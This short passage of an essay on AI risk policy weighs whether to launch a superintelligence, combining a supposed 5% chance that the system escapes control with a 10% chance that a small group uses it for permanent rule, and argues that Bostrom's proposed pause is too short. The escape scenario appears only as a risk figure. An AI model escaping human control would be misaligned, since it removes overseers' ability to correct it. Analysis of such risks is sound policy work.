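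The launch decision should also account for the danger that people will misuse an obedient system. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a superintelligence escapes control and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance that a small group uses it to rule permanently. The combined chance is 14.5%, and perfect alignment would reduce it only to 10%. If permanent tyranny were half as bad as extinction, the remaining danger would be equivalent to a 5% risk of extinction, still well above the launch threshold of about 0.9% in the earlier example with a background risk of 0.1% a year. Someone who accepted those figures should refuse to launch even a perfectly obedient system until better institutions had made its abuse much less likely. Bostrom's brief pause after the system exists would probably be too short to build those institutions, since treaties usually take years to negotiate.
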